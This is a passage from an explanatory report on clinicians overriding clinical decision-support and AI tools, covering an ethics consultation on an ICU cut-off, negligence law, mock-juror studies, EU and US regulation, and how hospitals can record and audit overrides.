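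Suppose Mr. Lind, aged 68, has severe pneumonia and long-standing lung disease, and is too confused to make decisions. A model estimates his risk of dying within 30 days at 75%, and the hospital's guideline advises against intensive care when that risk is above 60%. Dr. Novak, who runs the intensive care unit, wants to follow the guideline. Dr. Amari, the ward doctor, and Mr. Lind's daughter want him admitted to the unit. His record describes him as bedbound, but his daughter says he walked to the shops every day until last week. She also says he recovered well from a similar pneumonia two years ago, after a week on a ventilator in a hospital abroad.

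Dr. Amari requests an ethics consultation. While clarifying the request, the consultant finds that "bedbound" dates from the week after a hip operation eight months ago. Dr. Amari corrects this faulty input and reruns the model. The risk falls to 70%, still above the cut-off. The model cannot use the patient's earlier recovery.

The consultant now asks what the 70% means. The model predicts the risk of death, and a high risk doesn't establish that intensive care would fail. If 70 of 100 such patients die with intensive care, it saves 20 of them if 90 would die without it, but only two if 72 would. Dr. Novak may have data on how much intensive care helps these patients, and his answer could matter more than the score.

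She also asks how much the earlier recovery should change the estimate. Dr. Amari thinks it doubles the odds of survival, from 30/70 to 60/70, which would lower the risk of death to 54%. Dr. Novak thinks it raises the odds by only a fifth, which would leave the risk at 66%. The guideline therefore recommends admission on one estimate and recommends against it on the other. The consultant has no expertise in pneumonia and shouldn't try to settle this, but she can suggest asking another intensive care doctor.

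Then she asks who chose the 60% cut-off and why, which is the ethical part of the dispute. If the unit wanted to save beds for patients more likely to survive, that reason hardly applies on a night when it has three empty beds. If it wanted to spare dying patients the discomfort of a ventilator, the right cut-off depends on how the patient feels about that discomfort.

Mr. Lind can't answer, so his daughter has to report what he would want, which may differ from what she wants for him. She remembers him saying after the last pneumonia that he would go through it again, but that he would hate to end up unable to live at home. The consultant might also call his brother, in case Mr. Lind told him something different, and could then write the question as "The guideline aims to spare patients a burdensome treatment, but Mr. Lind seems willing to bear it. Is it justifiable to admit him above the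 cut-off?"

If his breathing gets worse before she has finished, the doctors have a good reason to admit him to intensive care for the time being, because they can withdraw it later but can't undo a death on the ward. His family may find withdrawing it harder than never having started.

If Mr. Lind would probably accept the burden and intensive care offers a real chance of recovery, the consultant might recommend a time-limited trial. The doctors would first agree with his daughter on what would count as improvement and what they would do if he didn't improve, then treat him for, say, three days. If his brother produces a statement Mr. Lind signed refusing another ventilator, the consultant should recommend respecting it, provided it is valid and applies to this situation, even if the doctors now expect him to survive. If the evidence about his wishes remains thin, the consultant might conclude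 that both plans are acceptable and explain the reasons for each.

The doctors still decide whether to admit Mr. Lind. According to ASBH's draft, clinicians generally have the authority to decide which treatments are medically indicated. A patient's representative can refuse a treatment but can't demand one that the clinicians consider inappropriate. This leaves Dr. Novak considerable power, so the consultant should ask what he means if he says intensive care "isn't indicated". He may mean that it wouldn't work, which is a medical judgment. If he means that a 30% chance of survival isn't worth the suffering, he is making a value judgment, and his training gives him no special authority to make it for Mr. Lind.

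Dr. Novak can reject the consultant's recommendation, but he should explain why. If the disagreement continues, the hospital may have a procedure for resolving it, and the courts are the last resort. Whatever happens to Mr. Lind, the consultant should also ask the AI governance committee and the intensive care unit to review the cut-off, because other patients who score 70% may not have a relative to argue for them.

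### What clinicians dislike about consultations

*Hospital Ethics Committees and Consultants* (2025), by Weiss Goitiandia, Axelrod and colleagues, draws on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres about end-of-life decisions. Clinicians who saw little use in ethics committees said that consultations took too much time and work, might not produce a clear way forward, and resulted in advice that nobody had to follow. Some thought the committee cared mainly about rules and protecting the hospital from lawsuits. The interviews were not about algorithms, but these complaints would apply to Mr. Lind's case.

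Ethicists who responded to the study accept part of this. Jordan Potter of Community Health Network in Indianapolis says a consultant sometimes has to slow things down to gather information. But Kusterbeck notes that some questions, such as who may decide for a patient who can't, take only minutes to answer. For a sepsis alert, though, even an hour is often too long, so a committee can help more by writing a policy in advance than by advising on the case.

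The complaint about enforcement is harder to satisfy. Committees with the power to decide would be more decisive, but they would transfer authority from patients and doctors to people who may never have met the patient. Potter also suspects that some clinicians are disappointed because they expected the consultant simply to endorse their plan.

Heesters responds to the charge of arbitrariness by recommending that consultants write their reasoning in the record. Doing so would also help with the suspicion about lawsuits, but it can't remove a conflict of interest. A committee whose hospital has bought an expensive prediction system may be reluctant to tell a doctor that she was right to ignore it. The AMA recommends including members from outside the hospital, which is a partial safeguard.

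Satisfaction surveys have had mixed results. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* surveyed staff at one medical centre and asked those who had requested a consultation to rate its effectiveness out of 100. The median rating was 71 among physicians and 61 among nurses, with wide variation. Those unwilling to call again mentioned poor experiences, disagreement with the advice, uneven quality and a lack of specific recommendations. The review *Clinical ethics consultations* includes a more favourable survey, in which 95% of physicians found consultation very or somewhat important in managing their patients. Neither result shows that patients received better care, and a consultant may get a low rating for correctly telling a doctor to respect an unwelcome refusal.

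Some conflicts need a conversation more than an ethical analysis. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), an ethics consultant says that requests for consultations often reflect poor communication between teams, and that many cases change once everyone discusses them together. If Dr. Novak had heard about the daily walks to the shops directly from the daughter, he might have questioned the score himself.

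### Algorithms that give ethics advice

Researchers have also proposed software to help with the ethical questions themselves. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 papers on the subject. The papers discussed five tools, but only METHAD had reached even the prototype stage.

METHAD takes information about a patient's condition and preferences and returns a number between 0 (against a treatment) and 1 (in favour). It uses three of the four principles common in medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. It leaves out the fourth, justice, so it would be a poor guide to a dispute over the last intensive care bed. In Kusterbeck (2024), *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman says that METHAD could handle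 only fairly simple cases and disagreed with human ethicists about 25% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often METHAD was wrong, because ethicists also disagree with each other and no test can establish the right answer.

The Patient Preference Predictor, still only an idea, would estimate what an unconscious or confused patient would choose, using data on what similar people want. The main argument for it is that relatives often guess the patient's wishes wrongly. Supporters also hope it would relieve some of the stress on relatives and be available in small hospitals without an ethics service. Critics reply that a patient's preferences are more than a statistical pattern, that the software could repeat existing biases, and that a prediction contradicting a relative's view might increase the relative's distress. Hospitals or insurers might also tune such a tool to favour cheaper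 treatment. Only one of the 44 papers was based on empirical research, so most of these hopes and fears are untested.

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about a hypothetical tool of this kind. The physicians were sceptical but did not reject it outright, and they thought more highly of human ethics services. When asked to describe its possible benefits in their own words, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity or less bias. However, 146 feared that it would dehumanise decisions, 55 worried that doctors would rely on it too much, and 46 expected wrong predictions. One physician pointed out that healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life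 and want full treatment. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers could therefore recommend withholding care that a disabled patient would want.

About 82% of the physicians surveyed had access to human ethics support, and 59% of those had used it. The physicians were judging a short description of a tool, and they might feel differently after using a real one. The survey also left out patients and relatives, whose views matter at least as much.

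Byrnes and Robinson (2024) argue in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI* that a doctor couldn't explain or justify a treatment decision to a patient or colleague if it rested on ethical advice from a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Language models can give fluent reasons for their advice, which partly answers the objection, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice.

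Klugman tested Google's Gemini on several cases in 2024. It did reasonably well on simple ones, became less certain as he added detail, and recommended an ethics consultation every time. Newer models can probably do much better, but Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics centre at a hospital in Washington, raises problems that a better model alone wouldn't solve. Typing a patient's details into a public chatbot may breach confidentiality, and talking to the people involved often brings out a fact that changes the question. He thinks these tools are more useful for answering general questions and suggesting what a clinician should ask.

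Such a tool would also give Mr. Lind's doctors another algorithm to override. If a preference predictor estimated that only 40% of men like him would accept a ventilator, his daughter's report that he would go through it again would be additional evidence. The doctors would have to decide how much to trust her memory, whether he meant it, and whether he would still feel the same now that he is sicker.

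## Legal duties and liability when following or overriding

An ethics consultant can advise Dr. Novak that admitting Mr. Lind is justifiable, but can't promise that a court would agree. A patient who sues over harm he blames on a doctor's decision will usually claim negligence. He must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and that the breach caused his harm. Doctors owe this duty to the patients they treat, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

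Whether a doctor breached her duty of care depends on what she could reasonably have known and done at the time. A doctor who overrode a sepsis alert because her patient had eaten his whole breakfast would have a defence even if he turned out to have sepsis. A doctor who dismissed the same alert unread was careless, but she could still argue that her carelessness made no difference to the outcome because a careful doctor would also have withheld sepsis drugs.

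A claim can fail on causation even when the breach is obvious. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis die if antibiotics start six hours late, and 25 die if they start at once. The delay then accounts for 15 of the 40 deaths (37.5%), so a family relying on these figures can't show that the delay probably caused their relative's death. If only 15 died with prompt treatment, the delay would account for 25 of the 40 deaths (62.5%), and the family could show this. On such figures, the delay is the probable cause only if it more than doubled the risk of death. Berz notes that an English court considered this test in a case about contraceptive pills, but that the test needs sound and complete data and judges have been reluctant to accept statistics in place of direct proof.

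| | How harm could arise | What could be a breach | What causation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | The treatment has a side effect or doesn't work | Giving it carelessly, or not mentioning a serious risk | Whether proper care or a proper warning would have prevented the harm |
| Right advice overridden | A disease goes untreated, or a drug injures the patient | Dismissing the advice unread, or for a reason no responsible doctor would accept | Whether following the advice would probably have prevented the harm |
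| Wrong advice followed | The patient gets a harmful treatment or a false all-clear | Ignoring evidence against the advice, or using the tool on an unsuitable patient | Whether a careful doctor would have found the error and acted differently |
| Wrong advice overridden | The doctor's own choice is also wrong | Choosing a treatment that falls below the standard of care | Whether a competent choice would have helped |

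### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

English judges can't easily decide whether a treatment was reasonable, so they rely on medical opinion. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and he suffered severe injuries. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital was not liable. Under the Bolam test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

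*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A child had died after a doctor failed to put in a breathing tube. The defendants won because their experts had defensible reasons, but the case confirmed that a court can reject an illogical common practice.

Dr. Parker would probably have a good defence under these tests whether she treated the small lung clot or monitored it, because guidelines leave that decision to the doctor. Her defence would be weaker if her only reason for rejecting PE-TER's advice was that she dislikes computers.

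Courts also use official guidelines, such as those from NICE, as evidence of good practice. A doctor who follows one is usually safe from liability unless the guideline itself is plainly flawed. If she departs from it, she needs to explain why, and a court may find a breach of duty if she can't.

### Whether more accurate software creates a duty to follow it

When a doctor overrides software that outperforms the average doctor, Berz thinks a claimant should have to show that the software's superiority was decisive for that doctor and that patient, which is rarely possible. The software may not outperform that doctor, and its advantage may not extend to patients like the one being treated. She therefore rejects the argument a patient's lawyer could make, that any reasonable doctor would follow the software's recommendation.

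On her account, a duty to follow the advice could arise only if several conditions hold. Using the tool must be lawful and suitable for the patient, so the tool needs regulatory approval and must be used within its intended purpose. A body such as NICE must have endorsed it, or its use must have become ordinary practice. Doctors need to know beforehand what data the tool was trained on and where it performs poorly, and to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made the particular recommendation.

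Even when all of these hold, a doctor can depart from the advice if she has a clinical reason, such as a patient who differs from those the tool was built for or evidence that the tool is biased. General unease about the tool isn't enough. Berz's paper is an argument about how judges should apply existing law, and no court has to adopt it. It covers only machine-learning models that analyse data, not older rule-based alerts or language models.

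Endorsement is the most useful of Berz's conditions, because one doctor can't test an algorithm on thousands of patients but NICE can ask for the evidence. Her argument from individual differences is weaker unless the doctor has additional evidence about the patient.

The need for an explanation is also doubtful. Berz suggests heat maps and lists of influential inputs, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did little to help clinicians resist a biased model. A tool could therefore provide the required explanation without becoming any safer to follow. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings they don't fully understand, because trials show that the drugs help. A doctor would have a poor excuse for ignoring an opaque tool because she couldn't see how it reached its recommendation if a good trial had shown that it saved lives among patients like hers.

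A doctor can also be liable for following a tool's advice. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. It might not be if the instructions warned against using it for such cases, or if the patient's symptoms clearly pointed to a tumour. When a mistake could be fatal and the tool gives no reason for its answer, the doctor may need to confirm it with an ordinary test.

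### Telling the patient and keeping evidence

Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery*, doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz applies this to software that is less accurate in some groups. If a doctor knows that a skin-cancer tool misses more cancers in people with dark skin, she may have to tell a patient with dark skin. If nobody has tested the tool in such patients, she may have no duty to say so, because no specific risk is known. This gives developers an incentive not to test. It would be better for doctors to mention a serious gap in testing even where the law doesn't clearly require it.

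A patient who wasn't told about a risk must also show that he would have chosen differently if he had known, so a patient who would have accepted the tool's result anyway has no claim for the missing information.

Missing records can help a patient's case if the hospital had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably. Berz argues that judges could do the same if a hospital fails to keep an algorithm's output or any record of how the doctor responded. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant because there was no duty to preserve it.

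### US law and the decided cases

In the United States, juries commonly hear experts for both sides and then decide whether a doctor was negligent. The traditional standard is the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Some states now use the broader standard of what a reasonable physician would do, which makes it easier for a jury to find that a common practice is careless.

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software, not all of them medical. They expect patients to struggle to bring such claims, let alone win them, until the law adapts. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello said that courts have said little about AI itself, so older software cases are the best guide.

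Two of the software cases concern who is responsible for a faulty product. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, patients claimed that a badly designed screen in drug-management software had misled physicians. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the court held that the claim was viable, which means only that the patients could pursue it. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* involved software for preventing heart disease. Under its licence, the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the court's reliance on this term as an example of how a contract can help a defendant.

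Pharmacists have faced claims for ignoring warnings. Fink (2009), in *Pharmacy Law*, describes a man who refilled a prescription for the painkiller tramadol and returned the next day with one for methadone. The pharmacist ignored an interaction alert, and the man died of an overdose. Pharmacy Times reports another case in which a judge let jurors consider punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and go beyond compensating the victim. The judge stressed that the pharmacist had admitted under oath to overriding the warning.

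Ignoring an alert makes it hard for clinicians to claim they did not know about the danger, which weakens their defence. But a doctor who has examined the patient may have a much better reason for overriding an alert than a pharmacist who could have phoned the prescriber and didn't.

It can also be unclear which experts may testify. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Ignores "Hard Stop" in Computer* (2021) describes a case in which a pharmacist dispensed levofloxacin despite a hard stop, and the court didn't let a physician testify about the standard of care for pharmacists. In a different appeal, a physician was qualified to judge drugs that a decision-support program had recommended. Holland & Knight (2018), a law firm, notes that the appeal did not settle whether a program itself has to meet a standard of care.

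Lawyers and safety researchers mostly worry about overrides without a reason. *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* (an EP is an emergency physician) advises doctors to argue that safety prompts are neither mandatory nor the standard of care, and warns that a skilled lawyer can make a routine override look like the act of a rogue doctor. In *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023), Dean Sittig, who studies medical software, says that a wrong decision looks more like an error of judgment than carelessness if the record shows the doctor saw and considered the software's advice. Following the advice isn't a complete defence either, since a lawyer can argue that the patient's condition required something else.

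### How mock jurors judge overrides

Because courts have decided so few cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covered the 1,356 who passed the comprehension checks and met other criteria.

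In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions are often decisive, so physicians' views matter more there than the public's.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German physicians | German adults |
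|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Gives nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In the 2020 experiment, doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving standard care therefore didn't protect a doctor who rejected the AI's advice. In the US repeat, the difference was only 0.42 for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held up, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI had shrunk by about two-thirds. Differences between the samples may explain some of this. Attitudes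 may also have changed. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who has run similar experiments, says that perceptions of AI are evolving quickly.

More troublingly, the German physicians considered it about as reasonable to accept five times the standard dose as to accept the standard dose, although a doctor should question such advice closely. They may have assumed that a hospital's approved system had a good reason for recommending the higher dose.

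These experiments cover only two of the four situations. The doctor either accepted advice that turned out to be wrong or rejected advice that Tobia and colleagues treat as having been right. Nobody rated a doctor whose override saved the patient. Such a patient would have no reason to sue, so jurors see only the overrides that went badly. The experiments also had no group without AI, so they can't show whether having the software raises or lowers a doctor's overall risk.

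Bernstein and colleagues did include such a group. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Each participant read one of five versions of the story, assigned at random. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

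Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had missed the bleed too, knowing what share of its all-clear results were wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. This information is relevant as well as persuasive, because if only 16% of a tool's alerts are correct, rejecting one is not suspicious in itself.

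The same team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how people judge her liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she read the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she read it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake was the same in both cases, so participants seem to have given her credit for the extra care. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the problem.

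### Blame is not the same as liability

Mock jurors read a short case description alone, without the competing experts they would hear at a trial. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real patient would have to prove. Most claims never reach a jury, although both sides consider the likely verdict when they settle. These experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts make a doctor look careless than of how often a doctor would lose a case.

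The public may also blame the hospital. In two 2026 studies by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, summarised by the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action after an adverse event if AI had been involved than if only a physician had. These reactions were weaker when the physician seemed to have worked actively with the AI rather than simply relying on it. People who consider suing may never bring a claim, let alone win one, but hospitals that want to avoid complaints have some reason to give doctors time to review the AI's advice properly.

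### What regulation adds

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, and Berz's account implies that this covers most diagnostic tools. Hospitals will also have to keep these systems' logs for at least six months.

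These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments in force since 27 July postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date appears to apply to medical devices, because it covers AI in products that already need safety certification.

The EU AI Act gives clinicians a power to override, but it doesn't establish who is liable if they use it badly. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, so courts would still decide a claim against a doctor over an override largely under national negligence law.

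In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration, but not programs that analyse medical images. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This condition makes sense for a drug alert that names the interaction and links to the evidence. It protects patients less if the doctor has no time to read the explanation, and meeting it doesn't prove that the advice was good.

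Guidance from professional bodies has similar limits. A doctor could cite the AMA's support for overriding as evidence that the profession accepts the practice in general, but she would still have to justify her own override.

### Whether the right to override protects patients

The right to override protects patients when the clinician has information the software lacks. In the warfarin trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where clinicians did not have that right, a hard stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

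Critics object that the same right makes clinicians responsible for errors they can't realistically find. A doctor can't discover from one patient that a model underestimates risk in a minority group. She also can't carefully read every warning in a hospital like the one in Riyadh, which had about three for each drug order. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 22 of 65 radiologists agreed that the time they spent on scans with false AI alerts outweighed the system's benefits.

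Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, link excessive drug warnings to malpractice risk. Electronic systems record more than paper ones did, so a lawyer may find the one correct warning a doctor dismissed among thousands of useless ones. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that if a colleague trusted the machine and a patient then killed himself, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

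Negligence law answers part of this objection, because the standard is what a reasonable doctor could have done in the circumstances. A doctor doesn't breach that standard by missing a bias that no doctor could have noticed. But she may still face a long lawsuit before a court clears her, and mock jurors judge doctors who disagreed with the AI more harshly. Contracts can make matters worse. Hospitals can negotiate over who is liable for faulty software, as Mello and Guha advise, but a doctor on the ward has no say in the licence.

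Several proposals would move more of the responsibility to the organisations that choose and supply the software. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for* (2025) analyses 31 legal cases and reported harms involving health insurers and state health departments as well as physicians, and recommends changing liability rules to reflect all of their roles. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, suggests hospital protocols that formally protect clinicians who override flawed advice after critically assessing it. Berz mentions no-fault compensation for areas where nobody can work out who caused the harm.

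A hospital protocol can't stop a patient from suing, but the hospital could promise to defend the doctor and pay any damages. This promise should cover any override for which the doctor had a reasonable clinical reason, even if it turns out badly. Limiting it to overrides of advice that proves to be flawed would be less fair, because a doctor can't know in advance which advice is flawed. No-fault compensation would help patients who can't prove a breach of duty, but it would also weaken one incentive to be careful unless somebody investigated the errors.

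The objection is therefore a good argument against making overrides the main safeguard, but not against allowing them. Removing the power to override would leave patients exposed to the software's mistakes, and the doctor would still have to explain the result to them. The hospital chooses the tool, sets the alert threshold and decides how many patients each doctor sees. If those choices leave a doctor ten seconds for a decision that needs five minutes, the hospital should bear most of the liability for the override.

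## Recording overrides and learning from them

If a hospital's computers record only which buttons doctors clicked, the hospital can't tell whether they had enough time or good enough reasons for their overrides. A reviewer needs to know what the software advised, what else the doctor knew, what she did, and how she planned to find out whether she was wrong.

### What to write down

The 74-year-old woman had a blood pressure of 152 in the clinic and readings in the 120s at home. Her doctor could override the lisinopril alert by typing "White coat, will monitor," but a colleague reading that note a year later couldn't tell whether anyone had measured her pressure outside the clinic, or who was supposed to monitor what.

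A better note takes perhaps 40 seconds:

"The alert advised lisinopril 5 mg for a systolic pressure of 152 in clinic. The patient brought three weeks of home readings, nearly all in the 120s, but the home cuff has not been checked. I am not starting lisinopril. A nurse will check the cuff on 14 May, and I will reconsider if it reads low or the home average reaches 130."

In this note, the doctor admits the weak point in her evidence and sets a date for testing it. With only the first note, probably nobody would have checked the cuff. If the nurse finds that it reads 15 points too low, the patient's home pressure is really about 140, and the doctor can start the drug in May.

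It also helps if the clinician writes down how sure she is of each override. If she is 80% sure of each of 50 overrides, about 40 should turn out to be right, and a reviewer can check whether they did.

The computer can do much of the recording. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, recommends keeping the system's name and version, the relevant inputs, the output, the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care, and any departure that matters for safety. The version matters because an update can change the score for the same patient data. The review's aim is "reconstructability", meaning that someone can later work out how the decision was made, and it advises against defensive notes about everything. That limit is sensible because in Riyadh, where inpatient orders produced about three alerts each, a 40-second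 note for every alert would add about two minutes per order. A hospital should ask for a full note only when a mistake could do serious harm.

### Standard reasons

Most systems have clinicians pick a reason from a list rather than write a note, and each hospital words its list differently. In 2024, Boxwala and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts these reasons into six domains. They collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 reasons from six organisations, then tested the categories in interviews and by sorting real reasons into them. The examples below are invented and all concern the lisinopril alert.

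| Domain | An override that would fit |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | She has had a bad reaction to lisinopril |
| It came in the wrong context | The alert appeared before the doctor had met her |
| The recipient disputes the evidence | The doctor thinks the guideline is out of date |
| The recipient worries about the health outcome | The drug might make her faint and fall |
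| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | She doesn't want another daily tablet |
| It is inconvenient or not feasible | She can't get to the follow-up blood tests |

The domains have 28 subdomains, and clinicians, patients and carers can all use them. Boxwala and colleagues kept "patient refuses", when given without an explanation, separate from the main taxonomy. Hospitals often use that reason, but it doesn't show whether the patient feared a side effect or couldn't afford the drug.

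The taxonomy was meant for researchers, and its terms are too abstract for a busy doctor. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest short wording for each subdomain, some of it with a blank to fill in, such as "Contraindication: ____". To give each reason a standard code, they advise registering the codes with HL7 first and, after testing, proposing them for SNOMED CT, a widely used medical vocabulary. They still want health systems to pilot the wording and codes, and their example wording is based on feedback from four interviews and the project's own expert group.

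Shared codes for override reasons make patterns easier to find. One US health system lists "Inaccurate allergy" as a reason and another lists "Allergy is erroneous", so an analyst comparing them has to notice that the two mean the same thing. Boxwala and colleagues give the example of doctors who often choose "Benefits outweigh risks" when they prescribe high-dose opioids after surgery. The health system might respond by changing the alert threshold for short-term surgical pain.

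That inference depends on doctors recording their real reasons. A doctor who wants to get past an alert can pick whichever reason is quickest to select, and an analyst will count it as a considered opinion. Analysts can at least recognize the gibberish that some doctors in Riyadh typed, but a plausible reason can mislead them more. The Harvard prescribers, for example, promised monitoring that mostly never took place.

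A hospital could measure how the order of override reasons affects doctors' choices by shuffling the list. Suppose doctors choose "Benefits outweigh risks" in 40% of overrides when it is listed first and in 25% when it is listed fourth. The 15-point difference comes from its position, since the patients are the same on average. The hospital could also let doctors leave the reason blank, because a blank harms the analysis less than a false answer. For serious alerts, it could ask doctors to type one fact beside the selected reason, such as "home average 124".

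### An audit, step by step

An audit should start with a random sample of both overrides and acceptances. Suppose doctors overrode a kidney alert 8,000 times last year and accepted it 2,000 times. The auditors draw 200 cases from each group and judge 60 of the overrides (30%) and 20 of the acceptances (10%) to be inappropriate.

The rate of wrong responses for the whole hospital is 26%, after weighting the two groups to reflect that overrides were four times as common as acceptances. Adding the groups together without weighting gives 80 wrong responses in 400, or 20%.

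The 30% is also an estimate, because a different sample of 200 overrides would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7/200, which is 0.032. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%. The hospital probably had between 1,900 and 2,900 inappropriate overrides of this alert. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so if the reviewers are too strict, the whole interval is too high.

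The reviewers should then judge each case without knowing its outcome. Even a sound override sometimes ends badly, and a reviewer who knows that it did will find it hard to call the decision reasonable. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a design for auditing how people correct clinical AI, shows how to prevent this. Reviewers see only the evidence available at the time of the decision. They can write their own correction before seeing a model's draft, and the system locks their earlier judgments before revealing that draft. Senior reviewers recheck cases, including a random 10% of those that would not otherwise be rechecked.

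When blinding is impossible, for instance because everyone on a small unit remembers the death, a reviewer from another hospital can help. Two reviewers should judge at least some cases independently, since the reviewers in Seoul agreed only modestly about doctors' responses. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* includes a pilot in which ten reviewers rated the same 50 errors. Such a pilot exposes unclear criteria before the audit begins.

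The auditors then classify the inappropriate overrides by cause. Suppose that in 27 of the 60, the doctor promised a blood test that nobody ordered, in 21 the alert displayed an old kidney result above the newest one, and in 12 the auditors could find no reason. The hospital can fix the first problem by ordering the test automatically when the doctor selects that override reason, and the second by correcting the display. Only the last 12 clearly call for a conversation with the doctors, and even those may result more from workload than from attitude.

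The 140 appropriate overrides are just as useful. If 84 of them concern patients on dialysis, the rule probably handles dialysis badly, and correcting it could remove thousands of pointless alerts a year. Before changing the rule, someone should check how many dialysis patients it flagged correctly.

If 40 doctors contribute five overrides each, and every override has a 30% chance of being inappropriate, six or seven of the doctors will have three or more inappropriate overrides by chance. With so few overrides per doctor, the auditors can give each doctor feedback on her own cases but have no basis for ranking her against the others.

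Finally, the hospital repeats the audit. If it now finds 44 inappropriate overrides in 200 (22%), the improvement is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 17, so chance could explain it. With 800 overrides in each audit, the interval for the same improvement would be about 4 to 12 points.

Some health services already learn from disagreements in a less formal way. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist for introducing AI in NHS hospitals, based partly on a study of disagreements between clinicians and fracture-detection software. In Pulse+IT, Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, describes a feedback loop for clinicians' overrides as one of the most valuable safeguards in Healthdirect's AI triage service. Neither source shows that patients did better as a result.

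### The outcome nobody sees

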